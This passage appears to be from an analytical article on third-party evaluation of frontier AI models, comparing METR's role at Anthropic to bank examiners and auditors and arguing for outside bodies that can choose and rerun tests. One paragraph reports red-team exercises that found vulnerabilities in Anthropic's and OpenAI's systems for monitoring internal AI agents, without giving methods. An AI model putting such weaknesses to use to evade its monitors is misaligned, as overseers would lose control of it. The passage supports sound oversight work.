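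Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but evaluators currently have less authority. A US bank can't dismiss its federal examiners, and they can order it to change its practices, though the public rarely sees their reports. METR can publish its conclusions but can't compel Anthropic to do anything. Even authority like the examiners' doesn't guarantee independence. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

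A less obvious problem is that an evaluator may share methods with the company it evaluates. A good financial auditor checks a company's ledger against its bank's records. METR's benchmark estimate used Anthropic's scores on Anthropic's version of the index, and according to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore find mistakes in how Anthropic interpreted its scores, but might not notice an error in the scores themselves. Rerunning even a small random sample of the tests would be a much more independent check. Using a different company's model to help with the analysis would also help, although models from different companies share errors too.

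### Are developers the best testers?

Developers have a strong claim to be the most competent testers of their own models. They know what is in the training data, so they can look for leaked test questions. They can also examine a model's activations, test unfinished versions and use vast computing power to find out what it can do. An outsider with a few weeks and limited access may fail to bring out a dangerous ability and wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue for independent evaluation in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, and some of them work for a company that offers it. Yet they concede that developers' tests are often sophisticated and that regulators rarely have the necessary expertise.

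Each new group that holds sensitive data gives thieves another target, which strengthens the case for limiting access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, including an attempt to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

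All this is a good argument for letting developers run most of the tests, but not for letting them be the only judges of the results. In August Anthropic's private estimate was close to the one METR later published, so the company was competent enough. But the public didn't have an accurate account of what the company already believed, and more skilled testers at Anthropic would not have provided one.

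Outsiders can also find things that insiders miss. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, also revealed new ones. These outsiders knew far less about the systems than their builders did, but they were looking for ways to defeat them.

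Goldfarb and colleagues compare a developer that evaluates its own model to a company that audits its own accounts or a drug firm that approves its own drug. The comparison is a better argument for adding outside checks than for taking testing away from developers. Companies prepare their own accounts, and drug firms run most of the trials of their products. Outsiders then examine the records, and regulators can demand unpublished data. A similar rule for frontier models would let developers do most of the testing but give an outside body the right to choose some of the tests, rerun a sample of the rest and read the unredacted results.
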